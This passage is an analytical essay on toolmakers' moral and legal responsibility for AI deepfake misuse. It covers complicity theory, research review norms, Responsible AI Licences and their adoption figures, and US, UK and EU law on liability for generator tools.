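Philosophers call a person who makes a deepfake an intervening agent, because that person's free decision comes between the toolmaker and the victim. The intervening agent naturally seems to bear all the blame.

Uniacke disagrees, arguing that a researcher who publishes a dangerous method is more like a bartender than like someone who refuses to tell the Gestapo where a Jewish family is hiding. The person who refuses may foresee that the Gestapo will carry out a threat to torture a hostage, but does not give them the means to do it. The bartender, however careful, can be almost certain that some customer will eventually drive home drunk, and does supply the means. Uniacke concludes that people must take account of another person's wrongdoing, and may have to answer for it, if they could reasonably foresee it and supplied the means or the opportunity. They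 also have a stronger obligation than a bystander to prevent it.

Miller accepts that an intervening agent may reduce the maker's responsibility without eliminating it. Responsibility may disappear when the harm is improbable, far in the future and dependent on many other people's choices. These conditions hold for the inventor of a basic statistical technique that image generators happen to use, but not for someone who publishes a face-swapping program, because the path from the program to a fake video is short and well known.

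The literature on complicity, which is about contributing to another person's wrong, adds finer distinctions. Ehni lists four degrees, from most to least involved:

1. contributing consciously to the success of the wrong;
2. causing or encouraging someone else to commit it;
3. encouraging others to be more tolerant of it;
4. disagreeing with those who condemn it.

A scientist whose published method later helps an attacker does not fit any of these well. Ehni compares the scientist to someone who leaves a pile of stones in the street and mentions that stones can break windows. This would usually be innocent, but if people nearby were known to be looking for stones to throw, it would be negligent, and the scientist would bear a low degree of responsibility. The comparison suggests that a maker's duty depends partly on the audience, so publishing a likeness method in a journal is different from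 posting a simplified version to a forum where members are asking for fake nudes.

Open tools also have many contributors, each of whom can say their part was small. Miller contrasts five men who each stab a victim once, all of whom are fully responsible for the death, with the hundreds of scientists who each made a small contribution to mapping the human genome. Most contributors to a training library resemble the genome scientists. Miller thinks that in many dual-use cases the researchers share responsibility for failing to take adequate precautions, not for the harm itself. This seems a fair account of what a toolmaker owes. The person who makes a deepfake is mainly to blame for it, but a toolmaker who ignored an obvious danger is responsible for that failure.

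### Three tools and three verdicts

The conditions give different results for a general training library, a method for learning one person's likeness, and an adapter built to make sexual images of a named person.

| | Training library | Likeness method | Sexual adapter of a named person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseeable misuse | Certain to occur, but of no particular kind | Fake images of people who have not consented | The purpose of the tool |
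| Severity | Depends entirely on the user | Grave for each victim | Grave for a known victim |
| What the maker can prevent | Very little | Some of it, before release | All the harm this adapter would do |
| Cost of restraint | Very high | Moderate | None that deserves weight |
| Verdict | Publish, with modest precautions | Assess the risk first, then limit or delay release if necessary | Do not make or share it |

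The maker of a library cannot block abusive training runs without getting in everyone else's way, because the same calculations teach a model to draw sofas or faces. Due care requires little more than providing sensible examples and refusing to help people who announce bad intentions.

The duty is heavier for the likeness method because its maker can predict who the victims will probably be and what kind of harm they will suffer. Before release, the maker could ask what the method would mean for people whose photographs are online, consult organisations that support victims of image abuse, and consider whether the research requires public code at all. The DreamBooth team took some care by withholding its code, whatever its reasons, but it did little to assess misuse, which it left to future research. It is harder to say whether due care required the team to withhold the method entirely, because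 the method has good uses in film and art, and the answer also depends on whether withholding it would have protected anyone.

The verdict on the sexual adapter differs in kind as well as degree. Uniacke's chapter is mainly about the doctrine of double effect, which can permit someone to cause a bad effect they foresee but do not intend, provided the good effect is important enough. The adapter's maker intends the bad effect, and there is no good effect to weigh against it. A later user only completes what the maker began. In Miller's terms, the adapter is not dual-use research, because harm is its primary use, as with a weapon.

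Many adapters fall between the likeness method and the sexual adapter, because they reproduce a real person's face but have no sexual label. The conditions favour a strict rule for these adapters because their makers know whose face they are reproducing and can ask that person for permission, whereas the maker of a general method cannot contact everyone it might harm. If adapter makers cannot ask, they can usually choose another face.

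These verdicts apply to sexual deepfakes. Researchers might be justified in withholding a method that made it much easier to design a dangerous pathogen, even at a stage where a method for reproducing a person's likeness calls only for precautions, because one misuse of the pathogen method could do much more damage.

### Norms that put the duty into practice

Individual researchers are badly placed to work out their duties alone. Ehni regards these duties as "imperfect" in Kant's sense, meaning that what they require depends on circumstances and judgement, and argues that the scientific community and its institutions should take on as much of the burden as possible. Politi (2024), in *The collective responsibilities of science*, similarly argues that scientists' competing responsibilities can be reconciled at the collective level. Research communities have developed several norms for this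 purpose.

In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the broader impact of their work, including possible harms, to make them think about misuse. A year later it replaced the compulsory section with a checklist. Technical reviewers can also flag a paper for ethics reviewers, who check the authors' thinking and advise the conference chairs. The chairs may ask for changes or reject the paper, though they rarely reject one on ethical grounds.

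The main weakness of conference ethics review is its timing. Researchers usually post papers online before a conference accepts them, and may publish code at the same time. DreamBooth appeared at its conference in June 2023, about nine months after a public version of the code. Even a perfect ethics review at that point could have improved the paper's wording but not controlled how people used the method. Conference review also does not cover hobbyists, or companies that release a model without submitting a paper.

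**Institutional review in biology.** Employers, funders and sometimes governments check biologists' work. *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens* reproduces principles that science academies from more than 60 countries endorsed in 2005. One is that "individual good conscience does not justify ignoring the possible misuse" of research. A US policy published in 2014 required institutions that received federal money for the life sciences to have a committee review certain kinds of experiment on 15 listed pathogens and toxins. An institution that breached the policy could lose its funding, a far stronger sanction than any conference has. The policy did not cover institutions without federal money. The government has since rewritten its rules.

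Reviewers can assess an experiment before it begins, while it can still be stopped, but they do not always do so. In December 2011 a US advisory board recommended that two papers on bird flu omit the details of their methods. The researchers had already made strains that spread through the air between ferrets. After a World Health Organization meeting favoured full publication, the board reversed its advice in March 2012, and both papers appeared in full that June. Selgelid attributes the reversal partly to a misunderstanding about how deadly the new strains were. Reviewers need expert knowledge that they often lack. In Germany, which has special committees for security-relevant research, scientists regularly ask for more guidance, according to the *Guideline on dual use and misuse of research*.

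Under coordinated disclosure, a computer security researcher who finds a flaw in a program normally tells its maker privately and allows time for a repair, often 90 days, before publishing the details. The deadline puts pressure on the maker, who might otherwise ignore the report. Nobody supervises the whole system, but a researcher who publishes early may lose a reward and the trust of colleagues, and a company that does nothing faces publication of the unrepaired flaw.

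This norm is less restrictive than permanent secrecy because it lets researchers publish eventually, but it relies on someone being able to fix the problem. The developer of a faulty program or a closed AI model can change it for all users at once. Problems with an open-weight model mostly cannot be fixed once thousands of people have downloaded it. The problem with a likeness method cannot be fixed either, because no update can protect a person's face.

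In March 2024 more than 90 scientists who use AI to design proteins published voluntary commitments, which others signed later. The signatories promised to avoid research likely to cause more harm than good, and to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders for dangerous sequences. They also supported checks on AI models before release. No outside body monitors whether they comply, and the only penalty for a breach is damage to a signatory's reputation.

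The DNA commitment is the most practical part. A protein design harms nobody until someone makes the molecule, which usually involves ordering DNA. Suppliers can therefore check orders, even from customers who signed no commitment. Sexual deepfakes have no equivalent stage, since the image itself is harmful.

Public criticism has a poor record of punishing makers whom these norms miss. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed 962 cases in the AI Incident Database, which collects media reports of harm involving AI. Only 48 had a recorded response, such as an acknowledgement by a developer. Incidents with no known developer or deployer, mostly deepfakes, seemed to provoke the greatest demand for action and new laws. The database reflects what journalists choose to cover, so it is not a fair sample of all incidents. But it suggests that when a deepfake causes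 outrage, people often cannot connect it to a particular toolmaker, so that maker has little reputational reason to be careful.

### The burden on the conscientious

Critics object that these norms burden careful researchers, who need them least. These researchers fill in the checklist, consult a committee and delay publication, but careless or malicious ones upload their code without doing any of this. Conference review, for example, did not constrain the engineer who rebuilt DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion.

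Miller gives reasons to expect the same problem among professionals. A company that judges an experiment too dangerous may go ahead anyway because it expects a less scrupulous competitor to do so. University researchers compete for status and funding, and governments compete for economic and military advantage. Thousands of scientists have worked on weapons of mass destruction, so Miller thinks it naive to rely entirely on scientists to regulate themselves. Research that follows the rules can also help people who break them, because they can read the published results while keeping their own work secret.

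Supporters of the duty can reply that careless people often depend on the work of careful ones. People who make sexual deepfakes at home rarely design their own training methods, and almost never train a large image model from scratch. If the few organisations that train such models took more care, their decisions would affect many users who have never heard of research ethics. Taking more care would not have the same effect with a technique that a competent programmer can rebuild from a paper in a few days. The duty therefore matters most in practice for developers of expensive base models, whereas conference review focuses mainly on papers.

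Heather Douglas's argument about autonomy is another reply to researchers who find review burdensome. The public will not accept serious risks indefinitely, so if researchers refuse to consider the consequences of their work, outsiders will eventually do it for them, probably with less knowledge of the field and less concern for its freedom.

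## The view that tools should be shared with conditions on use

Researchers who want to publish their code but fear its misuse have often had to choose between releasing it without restrictions and withholding it. *Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses is Necessary* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2024) recommends a third option, the Responsible AI Licence (RAIL), which sets conditions on use. Supporters think it lets developers publish while giving some protection to the people whom misuse would hurt.

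### How a RAIL works

According to the RAIL Initiative's *From RAIL to Open RAIL*, a licence counts as a RAIL only if it forbids certain uses and requires anyone who redistributes the tool or builds on it to keep at least the same restrictions. The Initiative, a volunteer group that includes AI researchers and lawyers, has promoted such licences since 2019.

A typical example is Open RAIL-M, which BigScience (2022) wrote for AI models of any kind. BigScience was the research collaboration that built BLOOM, an open-weight language model. The licence starts by granting broad rights, inspired by permissive open-source licences. Anyone may copy, share and build on the model anywhere in the world, free of charge and with no time limit. A similar grant covers patents.

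Paragraph 5 forbids the 13 uses listed in an attachment, which range from breaking any law to giving medical advice. One item bans impersonating people without their consent and gives deepfakes as an example. The licence counts fine-tuning as a use, so someone who trains the model on a former partner's photographs to impersonate them is arguably in breach before making any pictures.

Anyone who shares the model, or a derivative of it, must include the same restrictions in their own terms and give recipients a copy of the licence. They can choose the rest of their terms freely. Derivatives include modified models, new models trained to imitate the original, and almost certainly adapters. Running the model as an online service counts as sharing it. If one developer fine-tunes a base model and another builds an app on the result, both must pass on all 13 restrictions. In practice people often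 drop them, and *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) found that licences of this kind are kept at only 4.2% of the steps from model to application.

The duty to pass on the restrictions is also less demanding than it looks. The licensing lawyer Kyle Mitchell notes in *Open RAIL-M Is More Unclear Than Scary* (2023) that developers must make the restrictions enforceable, but the wording doesn't clearly oblige anyone to enforce them. It is unclear whether a person harassed with a modified model could sue the harasser under the licence.

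Termination is the weakest part of Open RAIL-M. People who bring a patent lawsuit over the model lose their patent licence, but no clause expressly ends the rights of people who misuse it, and the copyright licence is "irrevocable". A licensor could still argue that the permission never covered forbidden uses, since the grant is subject to the licence's other terms. BigScience also reserved the right to restrict misuse remotely, but this has little practical effect once the weights are on someone else's computer.

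Licences can be much tougher than this. The sample licence in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI* (Contractor, McDuff and colleagues, 2022) lets the licensor end the agreement after a forbidden use, disable the software, demand the return or destruction of every copy, and publicise the violation for a year.

### Data, applications, models and source code

A RAIL may restrict some parts of an AI system but not others, so the RAIL Initiative proposed a letter to identify each part.

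| Letter | What the restrictions cover | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| D | Training data | A collection of captioned photographs |
| A | Applications and online services | A face-swapping app |
| M | Model weights | A base image model or an adapter |
| S | Source code, including libraries and toolkits | A DreamBooth training script |

The letters always appear in the order D-A-M-S. A RAIL-MS, for example, covers a model and its source code. The prefix "Open" means the tool is free of charge and recipients can relicense it, even commercially, if they keep the use restrictions. A ResearchRAIL allows only research use.

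The letter in a licence's name matters because it indicates which parts of a release the use restrictions cover. BLOOM's licence restricts the model but not the underlying source code, which BigScience had obtained under ordinary open-source terms. The early DreamBooth tools had the same gap, because Stable Diffusion's weights came with use restrictions but XavierXiao's training code did not.

### Clauses on deception, medicine and law enforcement

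It is hard to write a list of harmful uses that ordinary developers can apply. One sample clause from Contractor and colleagues forbids spreading "untrustworthy information, lies or propaganda", terms that political opponents could each apply to the other's leaflets. BigScience's equivalent is narrower and applies only when the content is verifiably false and the user intends to harm others.

BigScience was less careful about labelling. Its licence for BLOOM forbids generating content "in any context" without disclosing that a machine wrote it, which, read literally, covers even trivial text such as a shopping list. In *Community feedback on the BLOOM Responsible AI License*, a thread that the BigScience member yjernite opened on Hugging Face, a researcher called murawaki objected that the clause threatened an entire research field. Murawaki works on hiding messages in ordinary-looking text,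 which could help people evade censorship, and labelling the text as machine-written would defeat the purpose.

The clauses most relevant to deepfakes have improved. BLOOM's licence, from May 2022, banned all impersonation, which would have covered even the impersonation of an actor who had agreed to it. Open RAIL-M, published that August, added the words "without their consent". *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) describes an online licence generator that puts ten mandatory clauses in every licence and offers 15 optional ones. One mandatory clause, a later version of the impersonation ban, forbids creating or altering a real person's appearance or voice without prior informed consent. None of the 25 clauses mentions sexual images, but this one covers a sexual deepfake even if its maker admits that it is fake. It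 would also seem to forbid blurring strangers' faces in a street photograph.

Both BigScience licences ban medical advice and the interpretation of medical results. A hospital could not use the model for either, even if a doctor checked every answer. The generator's clause is more sensible because it allows medical use by accredited systems, in supervised research, and by certified systems that a medical professional oversees. But users must work out which accreditation is "necessary", and may need a lawyer to do so.

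The law-enforcement clause has hardly improved. BigScience bans generating information for use in the administration of justice, law enforcement, immigration or asylum processes, such as predicting that someone will commit a crime. That example suggests the drafters were worried about predictive policing, but the wording would also stop a charity from drafting an asylum seeker's application, or an analyst from summarising evidence of image abuse for the police. The generator makes a similarly broad clause mandatory.

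Luis Villa, a lawyer and co-founder of the software company Tidelift, argues in *Evaluating the RAIL license family* (2022, republished by Sonar) that a one-page summary of the concepts in criminal and product liability law will wrongly forbid some things and wrongly allow others. The laws themselves typically run to hundreds of pages, and courts add thousands more to interpret them.

### From the 2020 proposal to Llama 2

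Software licences with moral conditions are older than RAILs. The licence for JSON, a widely used data format, contains the sentence "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil." Contractor and colleagues cite this wording as a warning, because most users can persuade themselves that they aren't evil.

They tried to do better with their own proposal, which they first circulated in 2020. The group included researchers from IBM and Microsoft, academics and a lawyer. OpenAI had recently held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and the group offered licensing as a less extreme alternative. They showed that developers could turn both ethical guidelines and technical fact sheets into licence clauses. For example, a weather model trained only on data from the northeastern United States might come with a ban on forecasting anywhere else. Clauses like this are aimed at well-meaning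 people who trust a tool too much, and who are much more likely than abusers to obey a licence.

In 2022, BLOOM became the first big test of sharing a model with conditions on its use. Carlos Muñoz Ferrandis, a lawyer at Hugging Face, told Analytics India Magazine that the project had ruled out an open-source licence because of the ways people might use the model. Stable Diffusion followed in August under a related licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, which brought use restrictions to far more people. Stability AI (2023) described the licence to the US House of Representatives as "our ethical use license".

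The licence for Meta's Llama 2, released in 2023, includes commercial restrictions as well as restrictions on harmful uses. Companies with more than 700 million monthly users need separate permission, and developers may not use Llama 2 to improve rival language models. McDuff and colleagues count the licence as a responsible AI licence in the broad sense, but it is not an OpenRAIL. Google's Gemma and several DeepSeek models also came with use restrictions, although DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence.

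### How widely developers use these licences

McDuff and colleagues measured adoption of RAILs through Hugging Face's public interface, which lists each model's licence. In January 2024 they found 174,163 model repositories with a licence. RAILs had grown from 1% of these licensed repositories in September 2022 to 10% in January 2023 and 24.0% in January 2024, about 18 months after BLOOM's release. RAILs ranked only fourth by downloads, behind the Apache, MIT and Creative Commons licences.

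Their 2025 study covered 1,704,180 models and put RAILs at 12.1%, against 61.5% for open-source licences. These percentages must refer to licensed models, as in 2024, because almost 650,000 of the models had a licence and 61.5% of 1.7 million would be more than a million. The apparent collapse in RAILs' share is therefore not a result of including unlicensed models. A tally in the Critical Science Reading Group's *Responsible AI licenses (RAIL)* (2025) supports this reading. It found 77,022 models with OpenRAIL tags that June, which is about 12% of 650,000 but only 4% of all the models on the site.

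| Study | Models counted | Use restrictions | Open-source or permissive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2024 | 174,163 with a licence | 24.0% | 55.6% (Apache and MIT only) |
| McDuff and colleagues, 2025 | Almost 650,000 with a licence | 12.1% | 61.5% |
| Chae and colleagues, 2026 | The 500 most downloaded, licensed or not | 21.2% | 61.4% |

The number of Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) nearly doubled, from 41,700 to about 79,000, while their share roughly halved. McDuff and colleagues describe adoption as increasing, which is true of their number but not their share. Over a million models had no licence.

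The 12.1% probably understates how common use restrictions are. It closely matches the tally of OpenRAIL tags, which suggests that it leaves out the separate Llama and Gemma licences. The figures in the table's last row come from *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), which examined the most popular models in January 2026. Of these, 17.8% had custom licences with use terms, and the Gemma models, another 3.4%, had a separate use policy. The sample is too different from the others to show a trend, but it does show that popular models carry use restrictions too.

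These counts are also weak evidence of how many developers chose a RAIL on principle. Image generators were the most common type of model under these licences in 2024 because many people had modified Stable Diffusion, whose licence required them to keep the restrictions. Some of the later fall in share may be due to people building on other models.

### Restrictions on training code

Most of this evidence concerns finished models. For training tools, the best evidence comes from the licence generator. Users created 308 licences with it between March 2024 and May 2025, excluding obvious tests, which McDuff and colleagues removed. Nearly half covered source code, which is surprising because developers had traditionally put use restrictions on models and applications. The licences show that some programmers want a say in how people use their code, but visitors to a RAIL website are not typical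 programmers, and they may create a licence without releasing code under it.

Users of the generator also chose fewer restrictions for source code than for models. That makes sense for a general training library, but a ban on making likenesses of people without their consent would suit a DreamBooth script.

Even a well-chosen clause may protect less when it covers training code than when it covers a model. Someone who used a restricted script to train an abusive adapter would break the script's licence. But that licence might not bind another person who downloaded the finished adapter, since they might never use the script, and it is doubtful that a model counts as a derivative of the program that trained it. The base model's licence would bind that person more reliably.

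Existing licences can also make it hard to add conditions. Contractor and colleagues note that version 3 of the GPL forbids adding restrictions, so a project built on such code cannot simply switch to a RAIL. The documentation for ccBT, a small software project, confusingly combines the GPL, which lets people distribute modified versions, with a RAIL that does not. Apache-licensed code is easier to combine with new restrictions, but anyone who dislikes them can use the unrestricted original.

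### How the licences are supposed to reduce misuse

Supporters do not expect a licence to stop a determined abuser. Contractor and colleagues call it one tool among several, and expect much of its effect to come without a lawsuit. A developer who chooses a RAIL signals that some uses are unacceptable. If enough developers do this, the signal may become a norm that newcomers follow with little thought, as they now do when they attach an MIT licence. The Open Source Initiative's *Should OpenRAIL licenses be considered OS AI Licenses?*, a discussion among supporters and critics, includes setting norms within the AI community among the licences' original aims.

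The licences may also make companies more cautious, which is the most convincing part of the theory. Corporate lawyers review the terms of the software their employers use, and are likely to reject a forbidden use rather than risk expensive litigation. SK Telecom's *CreativeML Open RAIL-M Guide*, for example, says that the prohibited uses still apply to a model fine-tuned from Stable Diffusion. Villa agrees that licences work best against "large, well-lawyered corporations". A company that sells access to an image generator might therefore block sexual deepfakes partly because of a licence, but people who make them at home have no legal department to review its terms.

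A licence can also give a host grounds to remove a model. The Critical Science Reading Group suggests that a developer who finds a violation should first contact the user, then ask the platform to take the model down, and go to court only if that fails. A host may find it easier to act on a broken licence than on a stranger's complaint that a model is immoral. But hosts can also write their own rules, which cover even models whose licences allow everything.

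McDuff and colleagues add that licences can fill gaps while governments decide what to do, and can be tailored to a particular model's weaknesses. A translation system that makes frequent mistakes may be fine for translating menus but dangerous for prescriptions. The system's developer can set a rule for it, whereas a general law could hardly set one for every such system.

This remains mostly theoretical. The adoption studies count licences and do not measure misuse, and McDuff and colleagues admit that tools for checking whether users comply are "severely lacking". Contractor and colleagues suggested that communities could publish lists of violations and find lawyers to pursue them for free, which would make the threat of enforcement more credible.

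### The burden on honest users

RAILs conflict with the Open Source Definition, as the RAIL Initiative accepts in its comparison of licences. Some critics would be satisfied with another name, such as "responsible source". The name matters in practice because Villa expects companies that insist on complete freedom in running their systems to reject the licences.

A more serious objection is that the restrictions burden the people who obey them. Villa predicted that hospitals would respect the ban on medical advice because they have large compliance teams. HeMthought the ban on harassment would be "completely ineffective" because serial harassers do not read licences. If Villa is right, BigScience's list of restrictions may stop a supervised medical trial without preventing any deepfakes.

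Honest users also have to interpret the terms, and they can get them wrong. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* says the licence forbids using the model to replace legal and financial advice, although the licence mentions neither. Anyone who combines models under different RAILs will probably have to follow the stricter set of restrictions. Open RAIL-M also requires users to make "reasonable efforts" to use the latest version of the model. Villa considers this one of the licence's most radical terms, since an update could disable a feature that a business relies on. Scientists who need an old version to reproduce a result would have a similar problem.

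Much of the burden on honest users comes from long, broad lists of banned uses. A short licence that banned making sexual images of real people without their consent would barely affect these users, because few have any reason to make such images. It would also be clear enough for a host or an app company to apply. Conditions on use are therefore much easier to justify as a few narrow clauses than as an attempt to cover every possible harm.

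Mitchell would also have the licences require developers to report suspected violations and allow victims to enforce the restrictions themselves. Villa suggests that drafters either consider letting third parties enforce the terms or accept that criminal law is probably much more effective against criminals once a model is public.

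## The view that limits belong in law

Villa's point about criminals suggests that the state should set the limits, since a statute applies even to people who never accepted a licence. Supporters of legal limits disagree about who the law should cover. Some would punish the person who makes a deepfake or launches an attack, but leave the tools unrestricted. Others would also hold the makers and distributors of some tools responsible.

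### Punishing the misuser

Laws against misuse fit easily with free software, and Stallman relies on them. They don't burden honest users, and they penalise the person mainly to blame.

Legislators have recently created such offences for sexual deepfakes. The US Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a federal crime to knowingly publish someone's intimate images without their consent, including AI-generated ones. It also gave platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The US offence does not cover someone who makes a deepfake and keeps it private. British law goes further and covers creating a sexual deepfake of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to create one. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, dates the start of the new British offences to 6 February 2026. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise making such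 images and then spreading them publicly, where this is likely to cause serious harm.

The weakness of this approach is that the police have to find the offender, usually after the image has spread. A pupil who passes round a fake picture of a classmate is easy to trace, but a stranger who runs an open model at home is harder to find, and the victim may never learn that the pictures exist. Prosecuting misusers also leaves the tool available for others to download.

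### How American courts treat toolmakers

American courts have long had to decide when the maker of a useful product is liable for what customers do with it. Most of the leading cases concern copyright. The law professor Tyler Ochoa, in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, traces them to 1911, when the Supreme Court held a film company liable for public showings of its unauthorised film of *Ben Hur*. The company had only sold the film to dealers, but it had advertised it for public showings.

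In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued Sony because viewers used its Betamax, an early home video recorder, to copy broadcasts. The Supreme Court ruled for Sony by five votes to four, holding that selling copying equipment does not make the seller liable if the equipment is capable of substantial lawful uses, such as recording a programme to watch later.

The file-sharing companies in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005) tried the same defence. People mainly used their software to copy music illegally, but it had lawful uses too. The Court held that anyone who distributes a product with the aim of promoting infringement, as shown by clear statements or other active steps, is liable for the infringement that follows. The companies had sought to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that a lawsuit had shut down. Their advertising revenue grew as people used the software more. They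 had also not tried to filter out illegal copies, though that alone would not have made them liable.

*Cox v. Sony* (March 2026) narrowed liability further. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 163,000 notices about subscribers who were sharing music. Over two years Cox closed 32 accounts for repeat infringement and hundreds of thousands for unpaid bills. A jury awarded the record companies $1 billion. The Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Cox, and seven justices held that a provider is liable for contributing to infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it, meaning that the service has no substantial lawful use. Justices Sotomayor and Jackson would have left room for liability for aiding and abetting. Ochoa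 objects that the majority ignored a difference between products and services. Sony had no further dealings with Betamax buyers, whereas Cox could cut off a subscriber once it knew what that person was doing.

The U.S. Supreme Court considered a similar issue outside copyright in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico had sued seven gun manufacturers for failing to take reasonable care to keep their guns from drug cartels. A federal statute blocks most lawsuits against gun makers over criminal misuse, so Mexico had to argue that the companies had aided and abetted illegal sales. To aid and abet a crime, a person must take an active step to further it and want it to succeed. The justices unanimously found that Mexico had shown only indifference, which was not enough because a merchant is not liable merely for knowing that some customers will misuse the goods.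 They contrasted the gun makers with a mail-order pharmacy in a 1943 case. The pharmacy sold a small-town doctor over 5,000 morphine tablets a month, while a typical doctor bought 400 weaker tablets a year. It had offered discounts, pressed for more sales and ignored official warnings.

None of these cases involved AI, and the first three rules below come from copyright law. If courts extended their reasoning to abusive AI tools, they would probably reach the following results.

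| Case | When a maker or provider is liable | General training library | Sexual adapter of a named person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Sony* | The product has no substantial lawful use | Not liable | Probably liable |
| *Grokster* | The distributor promotes the unlawful use | Liable only if its maker promotes abuse | Liable if the uploader advertises it for abuse |
| *Cox* | The provider induces the wrong or tailors the service to it | Not liable, even if its maker knows that some users are abusers | Probably liable on either ground |
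| *Smith & Wesson* | The defendant actively helps with a crime and wants it to succeed | Not liable | Liable if its uploader meant to help someone commit a crime |

The hard case is again the adapter that reproduces a real person's face and has no sexual label. Its uploader would probably escape liability under all four tests, because the adapter can make satire or harmless fan art and the uploader may have written nothing about sex. A hosting site's ban on explicit tags could help such uploaders by discouraging them from leaving evidence of their intent. The open-source deepfake project that Widder and colleagues studied would be even safer from liability, because its leaders have publicly opposed sexual uses.

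These tests are much more lenient than a moral duty of care, under which makers can be at fault for recklessness or negligence, but they are not the whole of American law. The statute that blocked Mexico's complaint about reasonable care protects the gun industry and does not cover AI developers. A deepfake victim could sue a developer for ordinary negligence, though it would be hard to prove that the developer owed the victim a duty and caused harm that someone else chose to inflict. Courts often treat an industry's usual precautions as evidence of what reasonable care requires. If most developers filtered sexual images out of their training data, one who didn't would find it harder to argue that it had taken reasonable care, so a research norm might acquire some legal force.

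Judges are reluctant to extend liability on their own. *Justices reject Mexico's suit against gun manufacturers* (Howe, 2025) quotes a separate opinion that faulted Mexico for attacking practices that "legislatures and voters have declined to prohibit". Holding makers liable for more than deliberate help with misuse will probably require a statute.

### Britain's offence for child abuse image generators

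Under section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence in England and Wales to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or in facilitating their creation. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Sections 73 and 74 create matching offences for Northern Ireland and Scotland.

A "thing" includes a program, information in electronic form and a service. The offence can therefore cover an adapter or a fine-tuned model, and probably a dataset or set of instructions compiled for the purpose. The images need not show a real child, because the definition includes realistic fakes and some drawings.

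A general training library should fall outside the offence, since nobody made or adapted it for creating abuse images. A base model's position is less clear if its developer carelessly left such images in the training data. The natural reading is that a careless developer did not make the model for that purpose, but no court has had to decide this.

People accused of possessing or supplying a generator, but not those accused of making one, have a defence if they prove that they neither knew nor had reason to suspect what it was. Other defences cover crime prevention, the intelligence services and the media regulator Ofcom. A host is not liable for a generator that a user uploaded if the host did not know about it and removed it promptly after finding out. If a company commits the offence, a director who consented to it is also guilty. The Act also lets ministers permit organisations to hold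 such tools for testing, which matters to safety researchers because testing a model could otherwise mean illegally possessing one.

The Act received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026. Section 72 did not take effect then, and in August the official text still marked it as prospective, with no start date. Lawyers at Osborne Clarke note that the Act also contains a separate offence for AI tools that generate intimate images, and that this offence applies to individuals and companies. A briefing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, lists making, adapting, supplying and offering among the conduct the new offences cover.

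These offences avoid much of the trouble with broad licences because they do not affect people who train models on furniture or aircraft parts. By punishing possession, they also allow the police to act before anyone makes an image, which the American cases do not.

### Nudification tools in the EU and the United States

Nudification tools, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes, are a commercial version of the same problem. The federal Take It Down Act does not ban them, but city and state lawyers have used older laws against them. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification websites, some based in Europe, under California's law on unfair business practices. Such a lawsuit can shut down a business but does little about a free model that people run at home.

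The EU's 2024 directive also deals with images and the people who spread them. In 2026 the European Parliament and the Council both backed adding a ban on nudification systems to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Such a ban would suit a specialised app well, but applying it to general image models would raise the question of how much a developer must do to stop users from making nudes.

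### People who modify models

The AI Act places most of its duties for general-purpose models on the companies that first train them. That leaves a gap, because a later developer can remove the safeguards that the Act encouraged. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) examines how to address this gap. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, whether by fine-tuning it or by building other software around it. These developers can raise risk by making the model more capable or by weakening its safeguards, and they may do so by accident.

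Williams and colleagues compare three policies. A government could regulate downstream developers directly, for instance by making them test modified models and report incidents. But these developers are numerous, ranging from individuals to large corporations, and they often know too little about the original model to judge its dangers. A government could instead require the original developer to guard against harmful modification. This puts the work on a few well-resourced companies, though they cannot foresee every change and may respond by restricting useful ones. The third and lightest option is to publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing liability law applies.

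They recommend guidance now, duties on original developers to reduce the risks of modification, and targeted rules for downstream developers who could still raise risk to an unacceptable level. This order makes sense for closed models, whose developers can control fine-tuning, but is less convincing for open weights. If the safeguards don't survive modification, requiring developers to install them gives little protection, and the regulator still has to regulate the people who modify the models, which it had hoped to avoid.

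The AI Act hardly applies to those modifiers at present. Its preamble allows that fine-tuning may create a new model, which could make the modifier a "provider" with duties of its own. Williams and colleagues report that the EU's AI Office expected this to affect very few people. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission set the usual threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model. Baio's 40-cent model of his own face falls far below it. The threshold spares hobbyists paperwork, but computing power is a poor way to identify harmful adapters because an abusive modification can take very little of it.

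### Product liability and free software

From 9 December 2026 the EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI systems, as well as to physical goods. People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that its maker was careless. The Directive covers only certain kinds of damage, such as injury, destroyed property and medically recognised psychological harm, which a deepfake can cause.

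The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a training script is exempt. If a company builds the script into a product it sells, a victim of a defect in the script can claim against the company but not the volunteer. A business that gives away weights to attract paying customers would have more trouble relying on the exclusion than a hobbyist would.

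Even without the exclusion, product liability would be an awkward remedy for deepfakes. It works best for what Widder and colleagues call implementation harms, where something is wrong with the product. A face-swapping program that produces a convincing fake is working as designed, so a victim would have to persuade a court that it was defective because it lacked a safeguard people were entitled to expect. The exclusion is still sensible, since volunteers cannot insure against every use of free code, and the company behind a commercial app is usually easier to find and sue.

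### The 2026 dispute over open weights

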